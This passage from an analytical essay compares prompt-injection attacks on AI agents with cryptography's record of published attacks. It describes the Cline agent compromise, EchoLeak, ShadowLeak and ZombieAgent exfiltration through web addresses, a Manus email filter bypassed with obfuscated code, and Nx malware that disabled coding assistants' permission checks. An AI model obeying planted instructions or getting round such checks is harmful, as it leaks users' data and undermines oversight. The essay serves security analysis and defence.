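| A stranger's text reaches the agent | Configuration: anyone could trigger it, and the title went into the prompt |
| The agent runs the stranger's code | Prompt injection, together with permission to run commands |
| Malicious files replace genuine ones | Configuration: a low-privilege job shared a cache with the release process |
| The attacker obtains the tokens | Configuration: the nightly build loaded cached files while it had access to them |
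| A test-release token can publish the real product | Configuration: both kinds of release used the same package |
| The token still works on 17 February | Human error in replacing it |

Only the second step involved fooling a model. The Hacker News similarly attributes the danger to the injection combined with a misconfiguration that gave the agent excessive permissions. Other attackers have reached release systems without going through a language model. Snyk compares the Cline attack to a 2024 attack on Ultralytics, an AI software company, in which a flaw in its automated GitHub jobs let attackers publish malicious packages. The account that attacked Cline had tried putting commands in the name of a code branch in New Relic's test repository. Its owner was apparently looking for any job that would run a stranger's text, and the one at Cline happened to use a model.

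Still, when Khan tested the attack on a copy of the repository, the agent followed the injected instructions every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and strong injection attacks succeeded against that model on only 4.7% of first attempts in the test reported by The Decoder. Installing a package is a normal part of investigating a software problem, and the address in the title seemed to belong to Cline, so the request probably looked like part of the job. A model with a low average attack success rate can still be vulnerable to a particular attack if a company's own setup makes that attack look routine.

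None of the fixes Cline announced depends on a model that is more resistant to prompt injection. The company removed the agent and said that any successor would have read-only access and could not run commands. It also stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a method that confirms where each release came from.

### Flaws that researchers found first

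In several other cases, researchers found a serious injection flaw and the vendor fixed it before any known attack. The security company Aim Security disclosed one of the best known, EchoLeak, in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. An attacker could email instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could read the email and put confidential data into the address of an image. The employee's software then sent the data to the attacker's server by requesting the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

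Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) describes two similar attacks on ChatGPT reported by the security company Radware. In the first, ShadowLeak, the attacker sent an email with hidden text instructing ChatGPT's research agent to add private data from the user's inbox to a web address and then open that address. OpenAI responded by preventing ChatGPT from altering web addresses.

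Zvika Babo, one of the researchers, then bypassed the fix with an attack he called ZombieAgent. The attacker's email supplied a web address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening the matching addresses in order, without changing any of them. Babo also found a way to make the leak continue in later conversations. He reported the attack in September 2025, OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, and Radware published it on 8 January 2026.

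Infosecurity Magazine does not mention criminals using either attack. Victims would have had trouble noticing one, because the data left from OpenAI's servers and never passed through their company's security software, though OpenAI was in a much better position to look. The lack of known victims is therefore weaker evidence that the attacks went unused than it would be for a fraud that empties bank accounts.

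Manus, an AI agent owned by Meta, had a filter that recognised hidden instructions in email. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Salt Labs got past it by writing a harmless test program in an obscure style that uses only a few different characters. Manus decoded the program, ran it, and only then warned the user. Meta has since fixed the flaw through its bug bounty programme, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass AI agent protections with JavaScript obfuscation*.

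Such discoveries are now frequent. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. All of these are researchers' tests of production systems, the third level of evidence. They show that a capable attacker could have stolen data from widely used products, sometimes for months.

A researcher also first reported Cline's flaw privately. The main difference is that Cline left the report unanswered for 39 days, and Khan's tests were publicly visible during that time. OpenAI took about three months to fix ZombieAgent, but an attacker would have had to discover that method independently.

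### How permissions change the economics

Google attributes the shortage of serious attacks to attackers not finding them worthwhile. Until recently, prompt injection seemed exotic, and even a hijacked assistant often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Google expects serious attacks to become more common as agents become more capable and criminals use AI to automate their own work.

Users are already giving agents the necessary access. TechRadar cites a survey by the security company Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 33% to their web browsers and 20% to financial accounts.

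The earlier formula for an attacker's return applies here with one addition. If an attacker reaches $N$ assistants, a share $q$ of them can do something valuable, each of those obeys with probability $s$, and each success brings in $V$, then the campaign's expected net return is

$$NqsV - C$$

Suppose an attacker spends $100 to send 10,000 emails, each read by an AI assistant. If 20% of the assistants can make payments, 1% of those obey the instructions in the email, and each payment is $50, the campaign brings in 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.01 × $50 = $1,000, for a profit of $900. If the assistants could only write summaries, the attacker would lose the $100.

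The 20% comes from the survey, but the other numbers are invented, and access to a financial account doesn't always include permission to make payments. Still, the example shows why a low success rate may not deter attackers. To make this campaign unprofitable through better models alone, developers would have to get $s$ below 0.1%. Requiring the user's approval for each payment would have the same effect if users refused more than nine in ten of the fraudulent ones.

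Prompt injection also weakens the argument that attackers have easier alternatives, because it is itself crude. Scammers can add an injection to a page they already use against people, as Zscaler's example shows. It follows from the sceptics' reasoning that criminals will use prompt injection as soon as enough agents can make payments, run code or send data without asking for approval.

Attackers have also used agents without prompt injection. Snyk reported that in August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for software developers, started the AI coding assistants already installed on victims' computers, switched off their permission checks and used them to search for passwords and other secrets. The attackers' code was already running, so they didn't need to trick a model. The assistants were useful to the attackers because users had given them access to so much, which is also why prompt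 injection is becoming attractive.

Few of the predicted crimes have been seen so far. No one is confirmed to have lost money to any of the web campaigns, and the Cline attacker could have done serious damage but didn't. Giving agents permissions has raised attackers' potential gains more than their known gains. The potential gains have risen most with agents that read strangers' text and can run commands or make payments without approval. For an assistant that only summarises web pages and can't open links or send messages, the sceptics' argument is still about as strong as it was in 2022.

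## What cryptography's record shows about published attacks

Prompt injection became widely known four years ago, and serious crimes that use it are still rare. Whether four years is a long time depends on how long attackers usually take to use a published attack. Cryptography, the study of codes that keep messages secret or prove who sent them, has the longest record for comparison. Sceptics cite famous cipher attacks that nobody ever used. People who treat published attacks as warnings cite a common saying among cryptographers that attacks only get better.

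Both can find examples partly because "broken" has a special meaning in cryptography. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and an attacker can always try every key, which is called brute force. An $n$-bit key has $2^n$ possible values. Cryptographers call a cipher broken if any attack is faster than brute force, even one that would take longer than the age of the universe. The Register (2011) used the word in a headline about AES, the US government's standard cipher, and added an explanation after many readers complained.

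### Theoretical attacks on DES and AES

IBM designed AES's predecessor, DES, around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES has a 56-bit key and works in 16 rounds. Each round combines part of the message with part of the key and looks up the result in a set of tables.

Differential cryptanalysis, which Eli Biham and Adi Shamir developed in the late 1980s, attacks DES with pairs of messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes in the key with an operation called XOR, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If $a$ and $b$ are parts of the two messages and $k$ is the unknown key, the key cancels out of the difference:

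$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b$$

The tables then turn some differences into others more often than chance would predict. For one input difference, the same output difference occurs in 8 of the 32 possible pairs, where an even spread would give 2. The attacker chains these likely steps across the rounds, looks for a pair of encrypted messages that fits the predicted pattern, and works back to the key.

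The attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) needs $2^{47}$ messages of the attacker's choice and $2^{37}$ steps of analysis. Brute force takes $2^{55}$ steps, since a symmetry in DES halves the number of keys to try. The attack therefore requires far less analysis, but a machine that holds the secret key has to encrypt all the messages. They come to over $10^{15}$ bytes, which would take about 28 years to send at 10 megabits per second, a typical speed for an office network at the time.

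Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, called the attack infeasible. He had helped to design DES, so he wasn't neutral, but he rightly pointed out that an encryption on the target's machine is much harder to arrange than a computation on the attacker's own. Comparing $2^{47}$ such encryptions with $2^{55}$ such computations is therefore misleading. Query counts in machine learning papers have the same problem.

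Biham and Shamir argued that the attack could still threaten valuable targets. It has about a 1% chance of success with only $2^{40}$ messages, which would take 81 days on the same network, and a thief forging a multi-million-dollar bank transfer needs to succeed only once. There is no known attempt to use the attack this way.

DES resisted the attack so well because IBM had anticipated it. Coppersmith revealed that his team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the tables to resist it. IBM kept this secret after talking to the National Security Agency, because the method would also work against many other ciphers. For about 15 years, the public literature lacked an attack that some people in industry and government already understood.

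DES was finally broken in practice because its key was short. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) announced that it had built a slower machine for under $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. Six months later, EFF (1999) and helpers worldwide found another in nearly 23 hours. The crude attack of trying every key had succeeded, as expected from the economic argument, but researchers had published that attack too, and the government was still promoting DES 21 years after the 1977 estimate.

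Published attacks have done less damage to AES. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) described the first attack to recover the key of the full cipher faster than brute force. With 128-bit keys, the attack takes $2^{126.1}$ operations instead of $2^{128}$. A computer that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about 3 trillion years instead of 11 trillion. The attacker would also need $2^{88}$ chosen blocks of data, far more than anyone has ever stored. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that the attack didn't threaten the practical use of AES in any way, and 15 years later that is still true.

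### MD5 and the forged certificate authority

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Software signs a document digitally by signing its fingerprint, so a signature on one document is also valid for any other document with the same fingerprint. Two such documents are called a collision. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than fingerprints, but with a good hash function, finding one takes too much computation to be practical.

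Ronald Rivest announced MD5, which produces 128-bit fingerprints, in 1991. Researchers pointed out weaknesses in 1993, and in 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu presented a collision, two files with the same fingerprint, which took about an hour to compute on a large IBM machine. The files differed only in a short stretch of random-looking data, so they had no obvious criminal use. Within three years, Marc Stevens and colleagues had developed a more useful attack, the chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings and then computes blocks of data that make the fingerprints match.

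This made it possible to attack the web. A browser trusts a secure website if a certificate authority, a company that checks identities, has signed the site's certificate. For *MD5 considered harmful today*, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) bought an ordinary website certificate from an authority called RapidSSL. They had prepared a second certificate that had the same MD5 fingerprint but made its holder a certificate authority. After they copied RapidSSL's signature onto it, every common browser would have trusted any site they vouched for, including a fake bank.

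The computation took hours on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. In a summary of the results on a cryptography mailing list, Finney (2008) reported that six certificate authorities still used MD5, 15 years after the first warning. They had signed about 9,000 of the 30,000 certificates the team collected. Besides the weakness in MD5, the attack required the team to predict everything RapidSSL would sign, including the serial number, so a random serial number would have stopped them.

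In 2012 security companies discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Windows update, using a Microsoft certificate forged with an MD5 chosen-prefix collision. Microsoft had stopped using MD5 for most purposes but had overlooked a licensing service that still signed certificates with it. Flame provides the fifth level of evidence, harm in the wild, and was discovered eight years after the first MD5 collision.

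When Stevens analysed Flame's forged certificate, however, he found that its makers had used a collision method different from the published ones. They evidently had skilled cryptographers of their own and might have managed without any public research. If so, the papers warned Microsoft but did little to help the attackers.

Ordinary criminals don't seem to have used MD5 collisions, even though by 2009 computing a basic one took less than a second on one processor core, according to Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues in *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5*. A thief who wants bank passwords can send phishing emails instead. But MD5 is still in use, and in 2024 researchers used an MD5 collision to forge login approvals in RADIUS, a protocol that network equipment uses to check who may connect.

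### The falling cost of a SHA-1 collision

SHA-1, which the US government standardised in 1995, produces 160-bit fingerprints. To find a collision by brute force, an attacker hashes many messages and looks for a match. Among $q$ messages there are about $q^2/2$ pairs, and each pair matches with probability $2^{-160}$, so the expected number of matches is

$$\frac{q^2}{2} \times 2^{-160} = \frac{q^2}{2^{161}}$$

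This reaches one half when $q = 2^{80}$, so brute force takes roughly $2^{80}$ operations. In 2005 Wang, Yu and Yiqun Lisa Yin published an attack that they estimated would take $2^{69}$ operations, 2,048 times fewer but still too many for anyone to carry out at the time.

Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020), brought a collision down to $2^{61.2}$ operations. They estimated its cost at $11,000, based on renting graphics cards for $35 a month each. Each extra power of two doubles the bill, so at the same prices an attack that takes $2^b$ operations costs about

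$$\$11{,}000 \times 2^{\,b - 61.2}$$

The table applies this to the earlier attacks. For chosen-prefix collisions, it scales from Leurent and Peyrin's separate estimate of $45,000 for $2^{63.4}$ operations.

| Attack | Operations | Cost at 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{80}$ | $5 billion |
| Collision, 2005 estimate | $2^{69}$ | $2.5 million |
| Collision, method used in 2017 | $2^{64.7}$ | $125,000 |
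| Collision, 2020 | $2^{61.2}$ | $11,000 |
| Chosen-prefix collision, 2013 estimate | $2^{77.1}$ | $600 million |
| Chosen-prefix collision, 2019 method | $2^{67.1}$ | $600,000 |
| Chosen-prefix collision, 2020 | $2^{63.4}$ | $45,000 |

The older figures are rough because an "operation" takes different amounts of time on different hardware. For example, *From Collisions to Chosen-Prefix Collisions Application to Full SHA-1* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2019) gave a range of $2^{66.9}$ to $2^{69.4}$ for its method. Leurent and Peyrin later settled on $2^{67.1}$.

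The table holds prices constant, so it shows only the gains from better mathematics, which made a collision about 220 times cheaper between 2005 and 2020. Hardware improved as well. In 2012 the security expert Bruce Schneier forecast that one attack would cost $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018, a fourfold fall in three years. At that pace, hardware alone would make an attack about 1,000 times cheaper in 15 years, so the 2005 attack might have cost around $2.5 billion when it appeared. It was impractical then, but it would have been wrong to assume that it would stay so.

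*The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) reports a collision that took about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics card time, spread over many machines. Tom's Hardware's *New 'Shambles' Attack Against SHA-1 Shows It’s Finally Time to Ditch It* puts the cost at $110,000 in rented computing. Schneier's forecast, which Stevens and colleagues quote, implies about $275,000 for that year. The forecast was somewhat too high, but accurate enough for a company to plan with.

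The chosen-prefix collision actually cost Leurent and Peyrin $75,000, because prices were higher when they ran it and they wasted some time. They used it against PGP, a system in which people sign each other's encryption keys to vouch for their owners. They made two keys with the same fingerprint, one in the victim's name and one with the attacker's name and photo. Anyone who checks the attacker's identity and signs the second key also unknowingly vouches for the first. The attacker can reuse one collision against any number of victims, so with 100 victims the cost would be $450 each.

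By then few potential victims remained, because browsers rejected SHA-1 certificates and only about 1% of the identity signatures that PGP users published in 2019 relied on SHA-1. No crime using a SHA-1 collision is publicly known. The best-known damage was accidental. Days after the 2017 announcement, a developer on WebKit, the software behind Apple's browser, added the two colliding files to the project as a test and broke its code repository.

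### Wi-Fi passwords and WEP

Other published attacks needed no such wait. WEP, the original security standard for Wi-Fi, encrypted each packet with the RC4 cipher. Each packet's key was a changing three-byte number, which the sender transmitted unencrypted, followed by a secret shared by everyone on the network.

In August 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that using RC4 this way exposes the secret. For certain values of the public number, an eavesdropper can use the first byte of the cipher's output to guess one byte of the secret. The guess is right about 5% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a random guess. With enough packets, the eavesdropper can therefore find the correct byte by choosing the most frequent guess.

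Within weeks, another team had recovered a real network's key with an ordinary wireless card, and programmers had released free tools that did the same. The attack needed several million packets, which a busy network might send in hours. By 2007, a better attack had a 50% chance of recovering the key in less than a minute, using about 40,000 packets.

Criminals did use this weakness. From 2005, intruders stole details of at least 45 million payment cards from the US retailer TJX. Canadian privacy investigators thought the intruders had probably got in through the Wi-Fi of two shops that still used WEP. A replacement had been available since 2003, and TJX was partway through installing it.

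Websites used the RC4 cipher differently, so it remained acceptable there for over a decade after it had become useless in another product. They didn't have to abandon it until 2015, after researchers had found other weaknesses.

### Error messages that reveal secrets

Some attacks work only if a server leaks information about the messages it decrypts, and they don't break the cipher itself. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher published one against RSA, a cipher that browsers used to agree on a secret key with a website. After decrypting a message, the server checked that it started with particular bytes, and many servers returned an error if it didn't. An attacker could record somebody else's encrypted message, send the server about a million altered versions, and use the errors to narrow down the contents of the original.

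Serge Vaudenay found a similar leak in 2002. Many ciphers encrypt data in blocks, so software pads the last block in a fixed format. The server commonly decrypts a block and then XORs it with the previous encrypted block, which the attacker can change. The attacker tries different values for the last byte of that previous block until the server stops returning a padding error. They then know the last byte of the altered plaintext and can work out the original byte. Each byte takes 128 tries on average, so a 16-byte block takes about 2,000. Brute force against AES would take up to $2^{128}$ tries, but AES gives no protection here because the server does the decrypting.

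Both attacks were easy to fix in principle, since a server only has to respond the same way to every faulty message. But the designers of the web's encryption protocol kept the vulnerable formats and relied on every programmer to make the responses identical. Some programmers hid the error message but let the server answer slightly faster when the padding was wrong. Others reintroduced the vulnerability when they rewrote the code.

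As a result, researchers kept finding servers vulnerable to variants of Bleichenbacher's attack. DROWN, a 2016 variant, exploited servers that still supported an obsolete protocol. It put about a third of secure websites at risk, and carrying it out cost $440 in rented computing. In 2017, 19 years after the original paper, Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found that 27 of the 100 most visited websites were vulnerable to slight variations of the original attack. They demonstrated it by signing a message with Facebook's private key.

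These were researchers' tests, but padding attacks have also been attempted in the wild, the fourth level of evidence. In 2010 Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong showed that Vaudenay's method worked on websites built with Microsoft's ASP.NET. Microsoft reported limited attacks within days and released an emergency patch. The lasting fix was a design change in newer protocols, which check that a message is genuine before decrypting it and so reject altered messages before processing the padding.

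### How long each attack took

| Attack | Published | Cost at the time | First practical break | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential attack on full DES | Early 1990s | $2^{47}$ chosen messages | None | None |
| Biclique attack on AES | 2011 | $2^{126.1}$ operations | None | None |
| MD5 collisions | 2004 | About an hour on a large computer | 2008, forged certificate authority | Flame, 2012 |
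| SHA-1 collisions | 2005 | $2^{69}$ operations | 2017 | None through crime |
| RC4 in WEP | 2001 | Several million packets | 2001, within weeks | Probably TJX, from 2005 |
| Bleichenbacher's attack | 1998 | About a million queries | Practical from the start if a server leaked errors | None confirmed |
| Vaudenay's padding attack | 2002 | About 128 queries per byte | 2003, passwords from an email server | Limited attacks in 2010 |

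These are famous cases, not a random sample, so the proportions mean little. Still, the resources an attack needed when it was published were a fairly good guide to whether and how soon it would threaten real systems. The two attacks furthest from practical never became practical, while the three that needed only queries or packets threatened real systems almost immediately. A company using the hash functions could follow the published estimates to see roughly how long it had before attacks became practical.

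The cost of an attack was not a reliable guide to the harm it caused. MD5 collisions were cheap to produce by 2008, yet the only known victims were the targets of government-grade spyware. Bleichenbacher's attack was practical for two decades without a confirmed theft. TJX lost so many card numbers because thieves could sell them and could pick up the store's wireless signal from the car park.

### Where cryptographic systems fail

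In his Turing Award lecture, Shamir said that cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated. He meant that attackers usually get the message without defeating the cipher, for instance by stealing the key, bribing a clerk or reading the text before the software encrypts it. Shamir had spent his career on breaking ciphers, so the remark wasn't self-serving.

The best early evidence is Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), which examined fraud at cash machines. Banks protected customers' PINs with DES and had designed their systems to withstand expert cryptanalysts, but the thieves were less sophisticated. One bank stored each encrypted PIN on the card without tying it to the account number, so a thief could write somebody else's account number on their own card and withdraw money with their own PIN. Another bank's branch manual included a test code that made one type of machine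 pay out ten banknotes, and people started using it three years after the manual was printed.

Anderson concluded that most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures. He gave cases but no percentages, because banks published almost nothing about their losses. He contrasted this with aviation, where investigators publish the cause of each crash and manufacturers learn from it. Banks had spent years defending against the wrong attacker because nobody told the designers how thieves worked.

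In *Why Does Cryptographic Software Fail?* (2014), David Lazar and colleagues studied 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities in the public CVE list from January 2011 to May 2014. Only 17% were in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that carries out encryption. The other 83% were in applications that used the libraries wrongly, such as apps that never checked a server's certificate.

In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), Jenny Blessing, Michael Specter and Daniel Weitzner classified the vulnerabilities in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. They found that 27.2% were cryptographic issues, while 37.2% were memory errors of the kind found in any software. The most notorious memory error, Heartbleed, let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory because the code didn't check a length. Within days of its disclosure in April 2014, someone used it to take about 900 people's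 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency, whereas MD5's weakness took eight years to cause comparable harm.

The percentages fit Shamir's remark, but they measure how common flaws are, not how much harm they cause. They also leave out most failures of the mathematics. Breaking a hash function weakens thousands of products, yet the CVE list may have one entry for it or none, while a missing check in an unpopular phone app gets its own entry. The studies are better evidence about where programmers make mistakes than about which mistakes matter most.

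Shamir's remark holds for AES because any other route takes less work than the $2^{126}$ operations needed to break the cipher. An attacker who could bribe an employee for $20,000 would not spend $5 billion on a SHA-1 collision, but might well spend $11,000. "Bypassed, not penetrated" describes systems in which one part is far stronger than the rest, so it applies to machine learning only if the model is the strong part.

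### How far models resemble ciphers

A published attack on a cipher usually isn't practical. Ciphers have a security margin, which is the gap between the best known attack and one that somebody could carry out, and designers can widen it while slowing encryption only slightly. In Biham and Shamir's results, breaking a 10-round version of DES takes $2^{24}$ chosen messages, or about 130 megabytes. Breaking 12 rounds takes $2^{31}$, 14 rounds $2^{39}$, and the full 16 rounds $2^{47}$. Each extra pair of rounds therefore multiplies the number of messages needed by roughly 200. Adding one bit to the key doubles the work of a brute-force search.

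Nobody has found a similar setting for models. Adversarial training reduced the accuracy of Gmail's file identifier by more than an email provider could easily accept. Making a model larger doesn't reliably help either, as the experiment with 250 poisoned documents showed.

Attacks on ciphers also usually begin with weakened versions. For a decade before the biclique attack, the best practical-model attacks on AES with 128-bit keys reached only 7 of its 10 rounds, so the remaining security margin was clear. In machine learning, researchers often defeat the full defence in the first paper to attack it. By cryptographers' standards, these defences were never secure, so best practice in machine learning is to test defences with adaptive attacks before anyone relies on them.

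The history of SHA-1 is a limited guide to when attacks on models will become practical. For SHA-1, the obstacle to criminal use of the published attack was computation, which got cheaper at a fairly steady rate. The obstacles to attacking a model are more often access, preprocessing and a lack of profit, which don't shrink at a predictable rate. They may last indefinitely for stickers on road signs, but they can disappear in an afternoon when a company connects an assistant to its email, a change that could not have been predicted from falling attack costs.

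WEP and the padding attacks are closer parallels. In both, the attack took few resources from the beginning, and its success depended on whether outsiders could collect packets or see a server's errors. They also show the limits of patching. Bleichenbacher's attack was still a problem 19 years later for protocols whose designers had told programmers to hide the errors. Changing the design eliminated it. For prompt injection, the equivalent change would be to separate instructions from data, which current language models can't reliably do. The nearest substitute is to restrict what an agent may do.

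In one respect, cryptographers have more reason to worry about distant threats than people who defend machine learning systems. An eavesdropper can record an encrypted message today and read it in 20 years if the cipher is broken by then, so a cipher must resist attacks that don't exist yet. Most evasion attacks don't work retroactively. For example, a new way to fool a spam filter won't deliver the spam it blocked last year. Images protected with Glaze are an exception, because an attacker can save them now and try to defeat the protection later.

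### Breaks that retirement prevented

Cryptography's record also makes published attacks look less dangerous than they were, because publication led people to replace some vulnerable ciphers before criminals could exploit them. Suppose researchers publish serious attacks on ten ciphers. Companies replace eight of them before the attacks become affordable, and criminals exploit one of the two that remain. Criminals therefore exploited half of the ciphers still in use, but a historian who counted all ten might conclude that 90% of the warnings were false alarms.

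Something like this happened with SHA-1. NIST, the US standards agency, deprecated it in 2011 and barred it from digital signatures at the end of 2013. *Freestart collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, 2015) reported a collision in the function's inner component, found after 10 days on 64 graphics cards. This didn't yet endanger any signature, but certificate authorities then dropped a proposal to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates through 2016. When the first full collision arrived in February 2017, the most dangerous use of SHA-1 was nearly over. The absence of crimes exploiting SHA-1 is therefore poor evidence that the 2005 paper didn't matter.

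Organisations were still slow to retire broken algorithms, and many companies reasoned, as today's sceptics do, that the attacks were impractical. *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* attributes much of the delay to an actual collision having seemed impractical for 11 years. The harm that did occur fell on organisations that were late to switch. Microsoft had forgotten one use of MD5, and TJX still used WEP in its shops four years after free cracking tools appeared.

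Machine learning has had much less of this protection. Google changed Gmail's file identifier and OpenAI changed its interface after researchers attacked them, but no company can replace its language model with one immune to prompt injection, because nobody sells one. Since vulnerable models stay in use, retirement explains little of why so few crimes against them have been recorded. Easier alternatives for attackers, low rewards and poor detection must explain most of it, and the first two depend on what companies allow their models to do.

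## Why researchers publish attacks, and whom publication helps

Researchers who publish attacks are trying to get papers accepted at conferences, not to supply criminals with tools. Conferences reward qualities that matter little to a fraudster, which may be another reason why criminals use so few of the researchers' methods.

### What conferences reward

A paper on an attack has to contain something new, such as a new algorithm, a new kind of target or a new assumption about what the attacker knows. The researchers also have to show that their attack beats earlier ones. This is easiest if everyone uses the same public dataset and reports the same numbers, such as the success rate, the size of the change to the input and the number of queries. None of these numbers measures how much labour or how many stolen accounts a criminal would need to carry out the attack, or the risk of arrest.

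To see what kind of research this produces, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. They found 88 on attacks on machine learning or defences against such attacks, and answered 12 questions about each.

| Feature | Share of the 88 papers | Change from 2019 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Focuses on an attack | 72% | No clear trend |
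| Tests only deep learning | 89% | From about 83% to about 93% |
| Uses image data | 63% | From over 75% to about 50% |
| Tests a real system | 20% | No clear trend |
| Measures a cost of some kind | 57% | From under 30% to over 60% |
| Doesn't mention economics | 27% | From about 30% to under 25% |
| Releases source code | 51% | From about 25% to about 65% |

The share of attack papers may be slightly higher than 72%. The table behind the survey lists two papers as defences although their titles describe them as attacks. Counting them as attacks would raise the share to 75%, the figure in the survey's appendix.

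The 20% figure for real systems is generous, because it includes tests on popular public models that a company might build into a product. Only ten of the papers tested a proprietary system. None tested a system that hides its verdicts from the attacker, as Facebook's spam filter and the commercial phishing detector do. Only seven papers used malware or phishing pages, which criminals need to get past detectors.

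More papers now measure costs, but usually not the cost of people's time. In their survey, Apruzzese and colleagues single out three papers that gave costs in dollars. One listed the price of its projector, a few hundred dollars for the cheaper models, and the other two listed the price of their queries, a few dollars. The survey covers only security conferences, so it leaves out the machine learning conferences where many papers on adversarial examples appear.

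### Whether this has changed

The survey ends in 2021, before much of the field turned to language models, and later counts measure different things. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) lists how many attack and defence papers various literature reviews cite. Ten of these reviews, from 2018 to 2025, together cite 403 attack papers and 335 defence papers, so 55% are about attacks.

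That looks more balanced than 72%, but it may not reflect a real change, because the ratio depends heavily on the topic. A 2025 review of membership inference against language models cites 43 attacks and 8 defences, while one on filters against jailbreaks from the same year cites 35 attacks and 58 defences. The ratio also varies between reviews of the same topic. Two 2025 reviews of how federated learning leaks data cite 1.8 and 2.9 attacks for every defence.

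The quality of recent papers is a separate problem. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found at least one methodological pitfall in every paper it examined on language models and security. The papers' authors discussed only about 16% of the pitfalls that were likely or certain to be present. None discussed "model ambiguity", which means not saying exactly which version of a model they used. This matters for an attack on an online product, because the company may change the model the following week. If the attack then fails, nobody can tell whether the company fixed the flaw or the attack never worked as described.

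elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed papers from 2022 onwards on attacks against network intrusion detection and concluded that the attacks had not become more practical. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) suggests that progress is slow partly because security teams see few such attacks and don't ask for protection against them, which makes tests on real systems less attractive to researchers. But without those tests, security teams have little chance of learning whether their products are vulnerable.

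Prompt injection is the clearest exception, because researchers now routinely test it on real assistants and coding agents. Much of this work comes from security companies rather than universities.

### Why crude attacks and failures are hard to publish

The trick that won the 2020 malware contest was simple and already known. It would appeal to a criminal, but a reviewer could fairly object that it adds nothing to our understanding of machine learning.

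Conferences do accept crude attacks if the setting is new. Apruzzese and colleagues praise a 2020 paper by Ben Nassi and others, who showed that real cars stop for a flat image of a person. The object detectors in such cars often give priority to human silhouettes, so the system arguably did what its designers wanted. A second paper that repeated the attack with a different picture would be much harder to publish, even if the attack worked just as well.

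Failed attacks are even harder to publish, because a reader can't easily tell whether the product is secure or the researchers made a mistake. The sticker tests on four cars are a rare published failure, and advice from the original researchers made a mistake less likely.

Publishing few failures can make attacks look far more effective than they are. Suppose 100 teams each try an attack on a different product, and it works on ten. If conferences accept all ten successes but only one in ten of the failures, readers will see ten successes and nine failures, and the attack will seem to work 53% of the time instead of 10%.

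Eykholt and colleagues argue that reviewers treat papers on defences much more strictly than papers on attacks. Reviewers often suspect, even without evidence, that the designers didn't test a defence enough. The review period is too short for more tests, so reviewers are likely to reject the paper.

Their main example of leniency towards attacks is the paper on hospital records, which appeared at a leading security conference in 2023. When the attacker knew the whole access log, the attack hid the improper access 77% of the time, and all of the extra accesses meant to cover for it went unnoticed. When the attacker knew only part of the log, these figures fell to 70% and 25%, so three-quarters of the extra accesses would themselves have looked suspicious.

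Reviewers have good reasons to be stricter with defences, since adaptive attacks have defeated so many of them, but this strictness also influences what people build. Eykholt and colleagues examined the 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM software library and found that all of them either filter the model's inputs or are meant to make the model more accurate under attack. A limit on queries, which might stop more real attackers, doesn't fit either category.

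### What simplified experiments are good for

Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each of the 88 papers is legitimate on its own, but they criticize what the papers leave out as a group.

An experiment on a single model can show why an attack works, which tests on products often can't. In one paper, researchers made Google Translate produce wrong translations by changing certain characters. The cause could have been the model or a bug in the code that prepares the text, and nobody outside Google could find out which. The difference matters because a bug in the code might take an afternoon to fix, while a weakness in the model might take years.

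Laboratory results can also apply to products that nobody has tested yet. In the 2022 exchange about Sophos, the researcher Battista Biggio said that he and his colleagues had never expected to beat a complete antivirus product. They wanted to show that models that learn from a file's raw bytes are insecure and need improvement. Magika, Gmail's file identifier, also reads raw bytes, and the researchers who attacked it needed to change only 13 of them.

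Many researchers would test products if they could, but companies protect their systems with confidentiality agreements, and the work can require equipment that most universities don't have, such as several recent cars. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that companies release rough diagrams of their systems, assign staff to answer researchers' requests, and set clear rules for outside testing through bug bounties. They don't expect companies to publish the systems themselves.

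### Companies that advertise, pay or stay quiet

Security companies publish attacks partly to attract customers. A dramatic demonstration on a popular product is good advertising, and a name like EchoLeak or ZombieAgent helps journalists remember it. A report that a product withstood every attack would attract few customers.

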